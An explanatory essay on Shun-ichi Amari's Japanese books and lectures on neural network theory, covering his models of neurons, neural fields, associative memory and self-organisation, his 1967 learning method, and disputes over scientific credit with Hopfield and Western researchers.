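# Shun-ichi Amari's Japanese books on the brain, the mind and artificial intelligence

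## The books and their author

Shun-ichi Amari (甘利俊一, born in Tokyo in 1936) is a Japanese mathematical engineer who has worked on the theory of neural networks, in brains and in machines, since the 1960s. He has also spent much of that time explaining the subject to Japanese readers. His main books for them are *Mathematics of Neural Networks* (神経回路網の数理), a 1978 textbook, and *Brain, Mind and Artificial Intelligence* (脳・心・人工知能), a 2016 popular paperback with an enlarged edition in 2025. In these books and related lectures, Amari argues that very simple mathematical models of nerve cells can reveal how a brain works, and that artificial intelligence shares some of the brain's principles without having a mind.

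Amari finished his doctorate in mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo in 1963 and went straight to Kyushu University as an associate professor. According to the National Diet Library's record of his memoir, he returned to Tokyo in 1967, became a full professor there in 1981, and moved in 1994 to RIKEN, Japan's large national research institute, where he later directed the brain science centre. Kazuyuki Aihara, a mathematical engineer who once worked under him as a postdoctoral researcher, credits him in a review of the memoir with building two fields, mathematical neuroscience and information geometry. Information geometry treats a family of probability distributions as a curved space, so that questions in statistics become questions about distances and directions in that space. The two fields are so different that Aihara's friends abroad have often asked him whether the two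 Amaris are the same person.

### The textbook of 1978

The publisher Sangyo Tosho brought out *Mathematics of Neural Networks* in 1978, with the subtitle "The Brain's Mode of Information Processing". Interest in neural networks was then low in much of the world. In Amari's April 2026 lecture *The History and Present State of AI and the Outlook for Future Civilisation* (AIの歴史、現状、未来文明の展望), the slides mark the years from the late 1960s through the 1970s as a dark period after the first AI boom, and describe Japan as a leading country in neural network theory during those same years. That is a participant's judgement, though the textbook itself is some evidence for it. The National Diet Library lists nine chapters for the 2024 reissue of *Mathematics of Neural Networks*, which in English run roughly as follows:

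1. Introduction: the mathematical study of neural networks
2. Mathematical models of neurons and neural networks
3. Randomly connected transformation networks
4. Macroscopic dynamics of neural populations
5. Mathematical foundations of statistical neurodynamics
6. Pattern dynamics of neural fields
7. Competition and cooperation in neural networks
8. Learning theory of the neuron
9. Information processing in self-organising neural networks

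Statistical neurodynamics, the subject of chapter 5, predicts the overall activity of a large, randomly connected network without following each cell. A neural field, in chapter 6, is a model that treats a sheet of neurons as one continuous surface of activity. A self-organising network, in chapter 9, arranges its own connections in response to its input, without being given the right answers. No chapter title mentions consciousness, emotion or artificial intelligence, which Amari took up for a general audience much later.

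The textbook seems to collect about a decade of Amari's own research. In his memoir, the heading of the chapter on his return to Tokyo after Kyushu ends with the textbook's title, and the chapter's sections cover much the same topics: statistical neurodynamics, the dynamics of neural populations, neural fields and self-organisation. They also include a model of associative memory, a network that recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it or from a related cue.

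Chikuma Shobo reissued the textbook in January 2024 as a 518-page pocket paperback in its Math & Science series. The National Diet Library catalogues it as a corrected version of the 1978 edition, but doesn't list the corrections or mention new chapters, so the theory is probably much as it stood in 1978. In its summary, Chikuma describes the book as the place where the core technology of AI began. This is generous, since the learning method that Amari's admirers usually cite comes from a 1967 paper.

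### The popular book

*Brain, Mind and Artificial Intelligence* appeared in Blue Backs, Kodansha's long-running series of science paperbacks. Its subtitle describes the book as unraveling the brain with mathematics. The enlarged edition came out in May 2025 as a 286-page paperback, priced at 1,100 yen, and as an e-book. The National Diet Library classes this edition as a book for general readers.

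Its scope is far wider than the textbook's. According to the Uenohara city library's catalogue, Amari traces the history of research on the brain and AI and explains how each works, in an account that runs from the beginning of the universe through the origin of the brain to the future of humanity. The 2026 lecture follows a similar sequence. It starts with the Big Bang and the laws of matter, moves on to life and evolution, which combine matter with information, and then to civilisation, which combines both with mind. In this account, the brain is a product of evolution and AI is a technology inspired by the brain.

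A reader's online notes, *Shun'ichi Amari, "Brain, Mind, and AI"*, cover three of the chapters but do not specify the edition. Chapter 2 discusses what the brain is and describes its parts. The cerebellum makes up about a tenth of the brain's weight but holds around 80 billion of its roughly 100 billion neurons, while the cerebral cortex is a sheet two or three millimetres thick with about the area of a newspaper page. Chapter 5 interprets the brain through mathematics and discusses whether brains learn as artificial networks do. Chapter 6 covers the history and future of AI, including TrueNorth, a brain-inspired chip that IBM built under an American defence research programme. According to the notes, the chip has a million artificial neurons and 256 million connections, and runs on 70 milliwatts.

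The new material in the enlarged edition is harder to identify, because neither Kodansha's summary nor the library records list it. The summary links the book to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won for work on neural networks. The closest guide is Amari's article *History and Development of AI, Future Society and Civilization* (AIの歴史と発展 これからの社会と文明), published in August 2025, three months after the book. It opens with the same prize, compares natural and artificial intelligence, and then discusses the effects of AI on society. The book's new pages may well cover the same topics, but that is a guess based on the dates.

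The prize raised a question of credit for Amari's colleagues. Aihara writes that a 1972 paper by Amari anticipated Hopfield's model of associative memory by ten years. For about two decades Aihara told his students at Tokyo, more than a thousand by his count, that it should be called the Amari–Hopfield model. He now regrets not making the case more widely. As a devoted former junior colleague, he is hardly a neutral judge of credit, but anyone can check which paper came first.

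### Other writing, and what is open to read

Amari also wrote on related subjects for Japanese readers before and between the two main books. Kyoritsu published his *Information Theory II* (情報理論II) in 1968, a year after his paper on learning, and he showed its title page on a slide in his 2018 invited talk to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). It is a different book from his *Information Theory* (情報理論), which Chikuma sells as a paperback.

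From June 1984 to December 1985, Amari ran a series on the brain's information processing in the computing magazine *bit*. The Scrapbox page *甘利俊一*, an online index of his *bit* articles, lists all nineteen monthly instalments. The series begins by comparing the brain with the computer, then follows the textbook fairly closely through the dynamics of neural populations, competition and cooperation, neural fields, learning and self-organisation. It also covers topics that do not appear in the textbook's chapter titles, such as how the two eyes' images yield depth and what became of the perceptron, an early learning machine. In the last instalment, Amari asks when anyone will manage to explain the brain. He was still asking a similar question in a 2005 magazine article, *Is a Mathematical Theory of the Brain Possible?* (脳の数学理論はできるのか).

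The memoir is *The Dazzling World of Mathematics* (めくるめく数理の世界, Saiensu-sha, 2024). Amari turned 88 while writing it. It covers more than 65 years of research in seven chapters, each on a stage of his career or a large theme, with anecdotes in between about foreign travel, secretaries and an incident with an unlicensed taxi. He gives many pages to the theories but says in the preface that readers may skip them and enjoy the story of one researcher's life. He leaves out citations, reasoning that anyone can now search for the literature, and lists his own English papers instead. The memoir is therefore a good guide to what Amari did and when, but a weaker one to what other people were doing at the time.

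He had a smaller role in a few other general books. He supervised *AI Shinsei* (2022), an introduction to AI by Ryota Kobayashi and Shigeru Shinomoto for people without mathematics, and took part in its closing discussion of whether AI can surpass humans. He is also one of five speakers on the origin of the human mind in the KOSMOS Forum's discussion volume *In Search of a New View of Humanity* (新しい人間観を探る), where one topic is whether anyone can build a robot with a mind. His books on information geometry are for specialists.

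Neither of the two main books appears to be free to read online in full. The open sources on the textbook are its table of contents and two sets of lecture notes with the same title, *Mathematics of Neural Networks*, both from the physics journal *Bussei Kenkyu*. Shinomoto, who later co-wrote *AI Shinsei*, took down the 1987 notes, which cover the single neuron, random networks, associative memory and learning, in that order. The 1989 notes cover the dynamics of networks, then learning, then a model of the visual system. Both sets record Amari teaching the same theory about a decade after the textbook, so they are a fair guide to the book's substance but not its wording.

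There is less open evidence for the popular book, only the catalogue descriptions and the reader's notes on three chapters. However, Amari has restated its themes many times. The 2018 talk covers free will, robots with minds and the ethics of AI. The same year, the Japan Science and Technology Agency published *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (人工知能と社会, 2018), a written version of a talk he gave to one of its study groups. The 2025 article and the 2026 lecture are the most recent versions. A view he expresses in one of these sources is his view at that date and may not appear in the book in the same form. The difference could matter because AI changed so much over the decade.

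### The model neuron

Nearly everything in these works is based on an idealised mathematical model of a nerve cell. A real neuron has a cell body, branching fibres called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called an axon that sends them. The axon meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse. Amari's 1989 notes describe how an electrical pulse arriving along an axon makes the synapse release a chemical transmitter, which changes the voltage inside the receiving cell. A single neuron has thousands or tens of thousands of such inputs. When their combined effect pushes the voltage past a level called the threshold, the neuron fires its own pulse, which becomes an input to other neurons.

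The model neuron keeps the adding and the threshold and drops the chemistry. Each input x is 1 if the sending neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. Each synapse has a weight w, a number for how strongly the sender excites the receiver (a positive weight) or inhibits it (a negative one). With three inputs and a threshold h, the unit computes

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ − h

and gives the output 1 if u is above zero, and 0 otherwise. *用語説明*, a short glossary from Waseda University, traces this all-or-nothing unit to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated the neuron as an element of logic.

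Suppose the weights from three senders A, B and C are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8, and the threshold is 0.7. If only A and B are active, the weighted sum is 1.1, which is above 0.7, so the unit fires. A alone gives 0.6, so the unit does not fire. If all three are active, C's inhibition lowers the sum to 0.3, and the unit does not fire. Of the eight possible combinations, the unit fires only when A and B are active and C is not.

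Learning means changing the weights. If the unit should respond to A alone but does not, a simple learning rule raises the weight of the active input, here from 0.6 to 0.8, and leaves the others unchanged.

| Active inputs | Sum before learning | Response | Sum after learning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | silent | 0.8 | fires |
| A and B | 1.1 | fires | 1.3 | fires |
| A and C | −0.2 | silent | 0.0 | silent |
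| A, B and C | 0.3 | silent | 0.5 | silent |

The unit now responds whenever A is active and C is not, and B no longer matters. Nobody wrote that rule into the unit. One example changed one number, which also changed how the unit responds to other inputs. In a network with many units, what the network has learned is stored in its whole set of weights.

A second version of the model neuron has an output that varies smoothly with u instead of jumping from 0 to 1. In a model of the brain, the smooth output can represent how often a neuron fires. It is also useful in a learning machine. With the all-or-nothing unit above, raising A's weight from 0.6 to 0.65 changes none of the responses, so there is no way to tell from them whether the change helped. With a smooth output, every small change in a weight changes the output a little, and a learning rule can use this to calculate which direction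 reduces the error. Stochastic gradient descent, the method of Amari's 1967 paper, depends on this.

No choice of weights and threshold will make a single unit fire when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is active and stay silent otherwise. To stay silent with no input, the unit needs a threshold of at least zero. To fire for each input alone, it needs both weights to exceed the threshold, but then their sum exceeds it too, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active. Adding a layer solves the problem. A layer is a group of units that all take their inputs from the previous stage and pass their outputs to the next. One unit in the layer fires if either A or B is active, and another fires only if both are. The first excites a final unit and the second inhibits it, so the final unit fires only when exactly one input is active.

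Connections can also run backwards or sideways, so that a unit's output returns to it through other units. Activity in such a network can continue after the input stops, and may settle down or oscillate. The textbook's chapters on neural populations and neural fields are about these networks.

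## How simple models were meant to explain the brain

The model neuron omits nearly everything that a physiologist would measure, so Amari needed some reason to think that networks of such units could explain a brain. The reason he gives is about method. In his 1987 lecture notes he distinguishes three ways of studying the brain:

- **Physiological method.** Researchers measure a real brain and infer its mechanisms from the data.
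- **Constructive method** (構成的方法). Researchers propose a model without worrying much about physiological detail and study how it behaves. If some of the behaviour resembles a brain function, they go back and look for the model's counterpart in the brain.
- **Computational theory.** Researchers start from what goes into and comes out of some process in the brain, and ask what computation it requires.

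Amari built the 1987 lectures around the constructive method. According to the notes, it comes naturally to physicists, who are used to studying what a system's many interacting parts do together. It also lets a theorist start before the biological details are known. Hardly anyone knew in 1987 how real synapses change with experience, so Amari assumed a rule and worked out its consequences.

He gave a more general reason in his 2005 article on whether a mathematical theory of the brain is possible. Amari argues that nobody could read the laws of thought, memory or language from equations for every synapse, electrical pulse and signal inside the cells, even if those equations reproduced the data fairly well. A theory of those things, he says, needs a higher level of abstraction. But in a 2000 article he calls the brain both a molecular machine and an information machine, and says that brain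 science should rest equally on biology and information science.

In later lectures Amari adds an argument from evolution. Evolution searched at random, used only the materials that living cells provide, and built new parts of the brain on top of older ones. These historical accidents make the brain's principles hard to identify by examining the brain itself. A theorist can first work out a principle in a simple model and then ask how the brain achieves the same thing. In his slides for a University of Tokyo lecture, Amari summarises this programme, mathematical neuroscience, in two lines: the basic principles of the brain's information processing, and their realisation through evolution.

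This argument gives a reason to try simple models, but also a reason to doubt them, because if evolution worked by patching, the brain may depend on tricks that no clean model would suggest. It also doesn't show which details a theorist can safely leave out.

The theory has four main parts: random networks, neural fields, self-organisation and associative memory. Judging by its chapter titles, the 1978 book covers the first three. No chapter title mentions associative memory, but the book may still treat it under learning or self-organisation, since Amari had published on it in 1972.

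### Random networks

Statistical neurodynamics starts with a network whose weights are random. Let X be the share of its n neurons that are firing. Each neuron adds up the weights from the active senders, about nX of them, and subtracts its threshold. If the weights have mean w̄ and variance σ_w², and the thresholds have mean h̄ and variance σ_h², then across the network the result has

mean = n w̄ X − h̄

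variance = n σ_w² X + σ_h²

A sum of many small random terms follows a bell curve, and a neuron fires if its own sum is above zero. The share firing at the next step is therefore

next X = Φ(mean / √variance)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a finite network the error is of the order of 1/√n, or around 1% for ten thousand neurons. One number now describes the whole network.

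For example, suppose every neuron receives a total input of 4X, and the thresholds follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A neuron fires if its threshold is below 4X, so the share of neurons that fire at the next step is Φ(4X − 2).

| Step | Start at 0.60 | Start at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
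| Final | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A share of exactly 0.5 would stay there, but any small disturbance sends it up or down. The network therefore has two stable states and can hold a trace of a past input after the input has stopped. With half the input and half the mean threshold, the rule becomes Φ(2X − 1), and the share settles at 0.5 from any starting value. If the neurons mainly inhibit one another, the rule can become Φ(2 − 4X), and the share swings between 0.97 and 0.03. In the 1987 notes, Amari shows that a single random network of this kind always has one stable level, has two stable levels, or oscillates.

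The hard part of the theory is justifying the use of the rule more than once. After one step, the pattern of firing neurons is no longer independent of the weights. In his 1989 notes, Amari says the rule still holds, in a broad sense, for a certain family of weight distributions.

The 1989 notes also describe how a random layer changes individual patterns. If thresholds are zero and weights average zero, two inputs that differ in a share D of their units produce outputs that differ in a share (2/π) arcsin √D. A 1% difference between inputs becomes a difference of about 6% between outputs. The layer separates similar patterns without being designed to, which is the kind of result the constructive method is meant to find.

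### Neural fields

A random network has no geography, whereas neighbouring cells in the cortex tend to have strong connections with one another. Amari (1977), in *Dynamics of Pattern Formation in Lateral-Inhibition Type Neural Fields*, treats a line of neurons as continuous. If u(x, t) is the average voltage at place x and time t, then

τ ∂u/∂t = −u + ∫ w(x − y) f[u(y)] dy + h + s(x, t)

Here τ sets the speed of change. The function f is 1 where u is above zero and 0 elsewhere, so the integral adds up the signals from all active places. The weight w depends only on distance. It is positive for near neighbours and negative further away, an arrangement called lateral inhibition. The constant h is the resting level, usually negative, and s is the input from outside.

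Suppose that there is no outside input and that only a patch of width a is active. At the edge of the patch the voltage must be exactly zero. The signal arriving there is W(a), the total of w from distance 0 to distance a, so the condition for a patch is

W(a) + h = 0

The patch is stable if W is falling at a. Widening the patch slightly then adds only inhibition at its edges, so the edges move back in. If W is rising at a, widening the patch adds excitation, so the patch keeps growing.

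Suppose w is 1 up to distance 1, −0.5 from distance 1 to 4, and zero beyond that, and h is −0.5. W then rises to 1 at distance 1 and falls after that, so it equals 0.5 at widths 0.5 and 2. The narrow patch is unstable and the wide one is stable. If a brief stimulus activates a patch narrower than 0.5, the activity dies out. A somewhat larger patch grows or shrinks to width 2 and remains after the stimulus has gone. Amari doesn't link this to a particular brain area, but the lasting patch is an obvious candidate for short-term memory of a position.

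Under the same equation, a weak uneven input makes the patch drift towards the strongest stimulation, passing over peaks narrower than itself. Two patches merge if they are close, repel each other at a middle distance and have no effect on each other when far apart. Amari proves that a one-layer field has exactly five types of behaviour, and that changing the background input alone can switch it from one type to another. With separate layers for excitation and inhibition, the field can also produce oscillations and travelling waves.

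The 1977 paper is pure theory, and good recordings came decades later. The closest match is probably in the fruit fly. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged the brains of flies walking on a ball in a virtual scene, with their heads held still. They divided a ring-shaped structure in the brain into 16 sectors and saw a single patch of activity that followed the direction the fly was facing and persisted in darkness. Two years later Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to start a second patch elsewhere on the ring, and the first one disappeared, as Amari's equation predicts if inhibition reaches all the way around the ring.

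The one-layer field seems to be a good model of a fly's compass but a doubtful one of a monkey's working memory. In 2016 Mikael Lundqvist and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex while monkeys held coloured squares in memory. If a stable patch of activity stored the memory, activity should have continued steadily through the delay. On single trials they found short bursts of rhythmic activity, at 45 to 100 cycles per second, which look steady only when averaged over many trials.

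### Associative memory

A computer finds a stored item by its address, which an associative memory does not need. Amari's rule for storing patterns, with each unit either +1 or −1, is

w_ij = (1/n) × the sum, over all stored patterns, of s_i s_j

Two units that have the same value in most of the patterns excite each other, and two that usually have opposite values inhibit each other. To recall a pattern, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

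Suppose a network of four units stores the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1, and the cue has the last unit wrong. Leaving out the factor 1/n and the connection of each unit to itself:

| Unit | Stored | Cue | Weighted input | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

The other three units outweigh the wrong one, and the network recovers the whole pattern in a single step. When the same weights store more patterns, each unit also receives interference from the patterns that the cue does not match. In the 1989 notes, Amari writes that because of this interference, a network that starts too far from the stored pattern often approaches it at first and then moves away.

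*Learning Patterns and Pattern Sequences by Self-Organizing Nets of Threshold Elements* (Amari, 1972) analyses both single patterns and sequences. Single patterns become stable states of the network. For a sequence, the weights link each pattern to the next one instead of to itself, so the network steps through them in order. According to the ModelDB database, a 2007 paper that models how a songbird's brain produces sequences cites Amari's. According to its title, bursts of firing that the cells generate themselves make the later model more robust. Amari's units have no such bursts, so a biological detail did matter in this case.

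### Amari, Nakano and Hopfield

John Hopfield published his model of associative memory in 1982. Amari considers the two models the same, which is mostly right for single patterns. Both use all-or-nothing units, the storage rule above and repeated recall until the network settles.

The name "Amari–Hopfield model" leaves out other people. Kaoru Nakano published a similar memory model, the associatron, in 1972, and James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen published related ones the same year. Amari offers his analysis as a theoretical basis for the associatron in the abstract of a companion paper, *Pattern Learning by Self-Organizing Nets of Threshold Elements* (1972). It seems that Nakano had a working model and Amari explained when and why such models are stable.

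Hopfield added two main things. One was an energy function,

E = −½ × the sum, over all pairs i and j, of w_ij s_i s_j

If the weights are the same in both directions and the units change one at a time, no change can raise E. The network must therefore settle at a low point of E, and the stored patterns are such points. This made the memory resemble a spin glass, a disordered magnet that physicists already had methods for studying, and many of them took up the subject. When all units change at once, as in Amari's version, the network is no longer guaranteed to settle, although recall still usually takes only a few steps.

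Hopfield's other addition was a figure for capacity. In his simulations, recall worked until the number of patterns reached about 0.15 of the number of units. The 1989 notes give a lower limit for n units, n/(2 ln n), because Amari requires every unit of a stored pattern to stay exactly as it was. For a thousand units that is 72 patterns, against Hopfield's 150. The expected number of errors in the first step is about 0.1 with 72 patterns and about five with 150. Hopfield would accept five errors because the result is still recognisably the right memory. As n grows, Amari's limit falls as a share of n, while Hopfield's remains a fixed share.

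The network can also settle into false memories, which are low-energy states that match no stored pattern. In a technical report on memory retrieval, Mori, Davis and Nara (1990) joined related patterns into cycles and found that their network removed noise better than the standard one because it avoided these false memories. Their weights were not symmetric, so the design was closer to Amari's networks for sequences than to Hopfield's network.

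The Kyoto Prize's citation, *Shun-ichi Amari* (2025), credits Amari's work on random networks with influencing Hopfield's. Prize citations tend to be generous, and all eight of this one's references are to Amari's own publications. The dates show that Amari's work came first, but not that Hopfield built on it. In his 2018 slides, Amari lists associative memory under the second neural network boom, which he dates from 1980, though the idea was eight years old by then and few people had noticed it.

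### Self-organisation

In the models described so far, someone has to choose the weights or the patterns. Genes cannot specify all the connections in a real brain, which number around 10¹⁴ according to the 1987 notes. In a short conference summary of his theory of self-organising fields, Amari compares the activity of a neural field to running a program, and the slow change of its connections to writing one.

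Christoph von der Malsburg had already shown by simulation that this could work. In *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex* (1973), he connected 338 model neurons at random to a "retina" of 19 cells and showed it bars of light at nine angles. With a simple learning rule, the neurons acquired some of the essential properties of cells in the visual cortex. Amari wanted to know when this happens in general.

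In his model, a cell receives a signal x through excitatory synapses and a constant inhibitory input x₀. Whenever the cell fires, the synapses from its active inputs grow stronger, and so does the inhibitory synapse. All of them slowly decay otherwise. Suppose the cell settles into firing for some group of signals with average x̄. Amari shows that it will then fire for a signal x only if

x · x̄ > (c′/c) x₀²

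where x · x̄ measures the overlap between the signal and the average, and c′ and c are the learning rates for inhibition and excitation. The cell has become a detector for signals like x̄, and the ratio of the two rates sets how choosy it is.

For example, suppose two equally common signals each activate three input lines and share two of them. Each overlaps with itself by 3 and with the other by 2. If the right-hand side is 2.7, a cell can become a detector for either signal but not for both, because each signal's overlap with the average of the two is only 2.5. If the right-hand side is 1.5, any cell that fires for one signal will come to fire for the other too, so the two form a single category.

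Learning at the inhibitory synapse matters because some signals are rare. A rare signal gives the excitatory synapses few chances to grow, so with fixed inhibition the cell might never fire for it. When inhibition is learned as well, it grows in the same proportion, and the condition for firing no longer depends on how often the signal occurs. In *Self-organization and pattern dynamics in neural nets and fields*, Amari (1981) states the general result that a network can form detectors for every signal in its environment. In *Theory of Self-Organizing Nerve Nets*, Amari (1979) applies the same mathematical treatment to feature detectors, categories and associative memory.

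If the cells also interact like those in a neural field, neighbours come to respond to similar signals, and the field becomes a map. In Amari's simulations with Akikazu Takeuchi, the map broke up into blocks, each responding most strongly to its own signal. Amari found this very interesting because the visual cortex has blocks of cells that respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. *Mathematical theory on formation of category detecting nerve cells* (Takeuchi and Amari, 1978) set out the theory of single detectors, and the paper on blocks followed in 1979. The 1978 book therefore probably includes the theory of single detectors but not the full account of blocks.

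The biological evidence in the 1987 notes is an experiment on kittens. Kittens that grew up seeing only vertical stripes had almost no cells that responded to horizontal ones. The notes credit David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, though the well-known version is Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper's from 1970. The experiment is good evidence that experience shapes the cells, but it doesn't support either Amari's learning rule or von der Malsburg's over the other, since both predict the result.

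### Are the models too simple?

The kittens illustrate a more serious objection to the constructive method, which is that a model can behave like a brain without working like one. If several mechanisms produce the same behaviour, finding it in a model is weak evidence of which one the brain uses. The simpler the model, the more alternatives there are likely to be.

In the 1989 notes, Amari acknowledges that real thresholds probably vary over time, and that he ignores interactions between dendrites and inhibition that acts on a synapse before its signal gets across. The associative memory is also unrealistic because its storage rule lets one unit excite some neighbours and inhibit others, and makes each connection equally strong in both directions. Most real neurons either excite or inhibit their neighbours, not both, and their connections are not generally symmetric.

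Amari replies that the principles come first, and how the brain implements them comes second. A model of associative memory is meant to show that a network can store many patterns in one set of connections and recall them from fragments. Theorists then need physiologists to work out how the brain does this with the cells it has.

The cerebellum is the best example of the full procedure. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from around 1960, has a fixed layer of connections followed by a layer that changes whenever a teacher signals an error. David Marr suggested in 1969 that the cerebellum has the same layout, with granule cells as the middle layer, Purkinje cells as the output, and climbing fibres carrying the teacher's signal. Masao Ito and other physiologists looked for changes at the synapses where the model required them and found them, although researchers still dispute how much of movement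 learning these changes explain. In his University of Tokyo slides, Amari pairs associative memory with the hippocampus in the same way, but that match is looser.

The reply is reasonable as long as someone carries out the second step, but for much of the brain nobody has managed it yet. Taro Toyoizumi, a theorist at RIKEN, writes in *Studying Theoretically How the Brain Works* (脳が働く仕組みを理論的に研究する) that experiments have advanced remarkably, but much of how the brain processes information remains a mystery. He expects theory to become as important as experiment, which is close to what Amari hopes.

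Newer theories also differ in what they leave out. In Amari's random networks, fluctuations average away as the network grows. In *The Physics of Brain and Intelligence* (脳と知能の物理学), Jun-nosuke Teramae of Kyoto University treats the brain's spontaneous fluctuations as the basis of its learning. He uses them to derive a learning algorithm very different from those in current machine learning, and argues that it accounts for many experimental results on the cortex. If he is right, Amari's averaging removes something the cortex needs for learning.

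## What artificial networks share with the brain, and whether they understand

Amari's models could be wrong about the cortex and still be useful to engineers, who can build whatever works. In his 2018 lecture, Amari says that AI should use technology to achieve what the brain's principles make possible, but that its materials can be entirely different and it need not look like a brain. Engineers, unlike evolution, can start from scratch. The slides for his 2026 lecture show mathematical neuroscience leading to both computational neuroscience, which studies how the brain realises a principle, and AI, which realises the principle by other means.

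### How much the two share

The most general principle that artificial networks share with the brain is that both learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Hardly anyone disputes this, but the claim is weak because very different learning rules would fit it. Research on vision provides better evidence of a close match. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared artificial networks with recordings from monkeys that were looking at pictures of objects. The better a network was at recognising the objects, the better its units predicted the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area, although the networks had not been trained on brain data. The best network accounted for about half of the explainable variation in those responses. In his 2025 article Amari recommends research of this kind and suggests that the associations in a large language model might serve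 as a model of human thought.

The learning process matches less well. The standard method for training deep networks sends error signals backwards along the connections that carry activity forwards, and Francis Crick objected in 1989 that axons don't work like that. The amounts of data also differ greatly. A 13-year-old has probably encountered fewer than 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word fragments. Amari can accept both differences because he expects the mechanisms to differ. But he doesn't say how different two mechanisms can be and still share a principle, so this part of his claim is hard to test.

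### The 1967 method

In Rosenblatt's perceptron only the last layer learned, because a teacher could supply the right answer for an output unit, but nobody knew it for a unit in the middle. A middle unit could be judged only by its effect on the final output. Amari writes that he made this possible in 1967 by replacing the all-or-nothing units with smooth ones.

If the network's output for an input x is g(x, w), and the right answer is y, the error is

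L = |y − g(x, w)|²

and after each example every weight changes by the rule

w → w − c ∂L/∂w

The slope ∂L/∂w measures how fast the error rises as that weight rises, and c sets the size of the step.

Suppose an input of 1 reaches a middle unit through a weight w of 0.5. The unit's output is 1/(1 + e^(−w)), or 0.62. It goes to the final unit through a weight v of 1, so the network's output is also 0.62. The right answer is 1. The slope of the squared error is −0.47 for v and −0.18 for w. The slope for w is proportional to the product of the output error, the weight v and the steepness of the middle unit's response. With c at 0.5, v rises to 1.24 and w to 0.59. The output rises to 0.79, and the squared error falls from 0.14 to 0.04. An all-or-nothing middle unit with its threshold at zero would have given 1 for both values of w, so the slope for w would have been zero and w would never have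 changed.

Most of the 1967 paper deals with single-layer classifiers. Amari proves that they converge, shows that larger steps make learning faster but less accurate, and extends the theory to more general functions, including networks with several layers. According to Amari, the reviewers said the method would be of no use, but the American journal still published the paper. The statistician Toshio Kitagawa then invited him to write a volume for a series on information theory, and Amari agreed on condition that he could write only about his own work. The resulting book, *Information Theory II* (1968), includes a computer simulation in which a multilayer network learned to separate two classes of patterns that no single-layer network could.

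### Was it the first deep learning?

Amari believes that this was the world's first simulation of deep learning, but that depends on what counts as deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has written long histories of the field, reviewed the dates in a Tokyo talk published by Sakana AI (2026), the company he advises. He puts the start of deep learning in 1965, when Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Soviet Ukraine trained networks one layer at a time. A 1971 paper by Ivakhnenko used eight layers to forecast the British economy. Schmidhuber credits Amari with the next step, which was to train a whole network at once. Amari's network had five layers, but Schmidhuber adds in his written history that only two of them could learn. Schmidhuber has his own long-running disputes over credit, and he chose the Japanese examples for a Japanese audience, but his dates support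 a narrower version of Amari's claim, that the simulation was probably the first to train several layers together by following the slope of the error.

Amari's other claim, that the same idea took almost twenty years to appear in the West, is less accurate. Gradient descent uses slopes to decide which way to change a network's weights, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to calculate millions of them. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million runs for a million weights. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes in a single backward pass. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in Finland in 1970, in a thesis on rounding errors, and Paul Werbos developed it for neural networks between 1974 and 1982. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that middle layers trained with backpropagation learn useful representations, which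 convinced other researchers. Amari's simulation had appeared only in a Japanese book, which few of them could have read. In the 2025 article he calls the Nobel committee's choice reasonable in its way, because Japan had neither the vision nor the drive to turn these ideas into an industry.

### Attention as associative memory

In his 2026 slides, Amari also compares associative memory with attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier words when it processes a new one. The mathematics is very close. If a memory stores pairs of patterns, x₁ with y₁, x₂ with y₂ and so on, a cue q retrieves

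(q · x₁) y₁ + (q · x₂) y₂ + …

so each stored answer counts in proportion to how well its partner matches the cue. Attention computes the same kind of sum, but first converts the matches into shares that add up to 1 and exaggerates the differences between them.

Suppose the stored answers are 10 and 20, and the cue matches their partners by 0.9 and 0.1. The simple memory returns 11 because the second pair interferes. If attention multiplies the matches by 10 before converting them to weights, the first pair gets 99.97% of the weight and the answer is 10.003. Schmidhuber says he published a version without the conversion step in 1991, and in 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues proved that standard attention is equivalent to one step of recall in an updated Hopfield network. Attention still differs greatly from Amari's network in what it stores, because it holds pairs from the current text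 and loses them when the text is gone, while the memories in Amari's network last as long as its weights.

### Practice ahead of theory

Amari's main complaint about deep learning is that nobody really knows why it works. In 2018 he gave the example of engineers who find that a network with 100 layers fails, try 200, and cannot explain why that is better. His deeper worry is about the number of weights. By the classical theory, a model with P adjustable parameters and N training examples has

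error on new examples ≈ error on training examples + a penalty proportional to P/N

Adding parameters always reduces the training error, but eventually the model starts to fit chance patterns in the data and the penalty outweighs the gain. In a 2019 preface to one of his books on information geometry, Amari recalls a second reason for pessimism. Large networks were thought to have many poor solutions that no small change in the weights would improve, and gradient descent would get stuck in one.

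Deep networks did not follow these rules. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 photographs. It learned the labels perfectly even when they were assigned at random, so it had enough capacity to memorise them all. Yet when trained on the true labels, it also labelled more than 85% of new photographs correctly.

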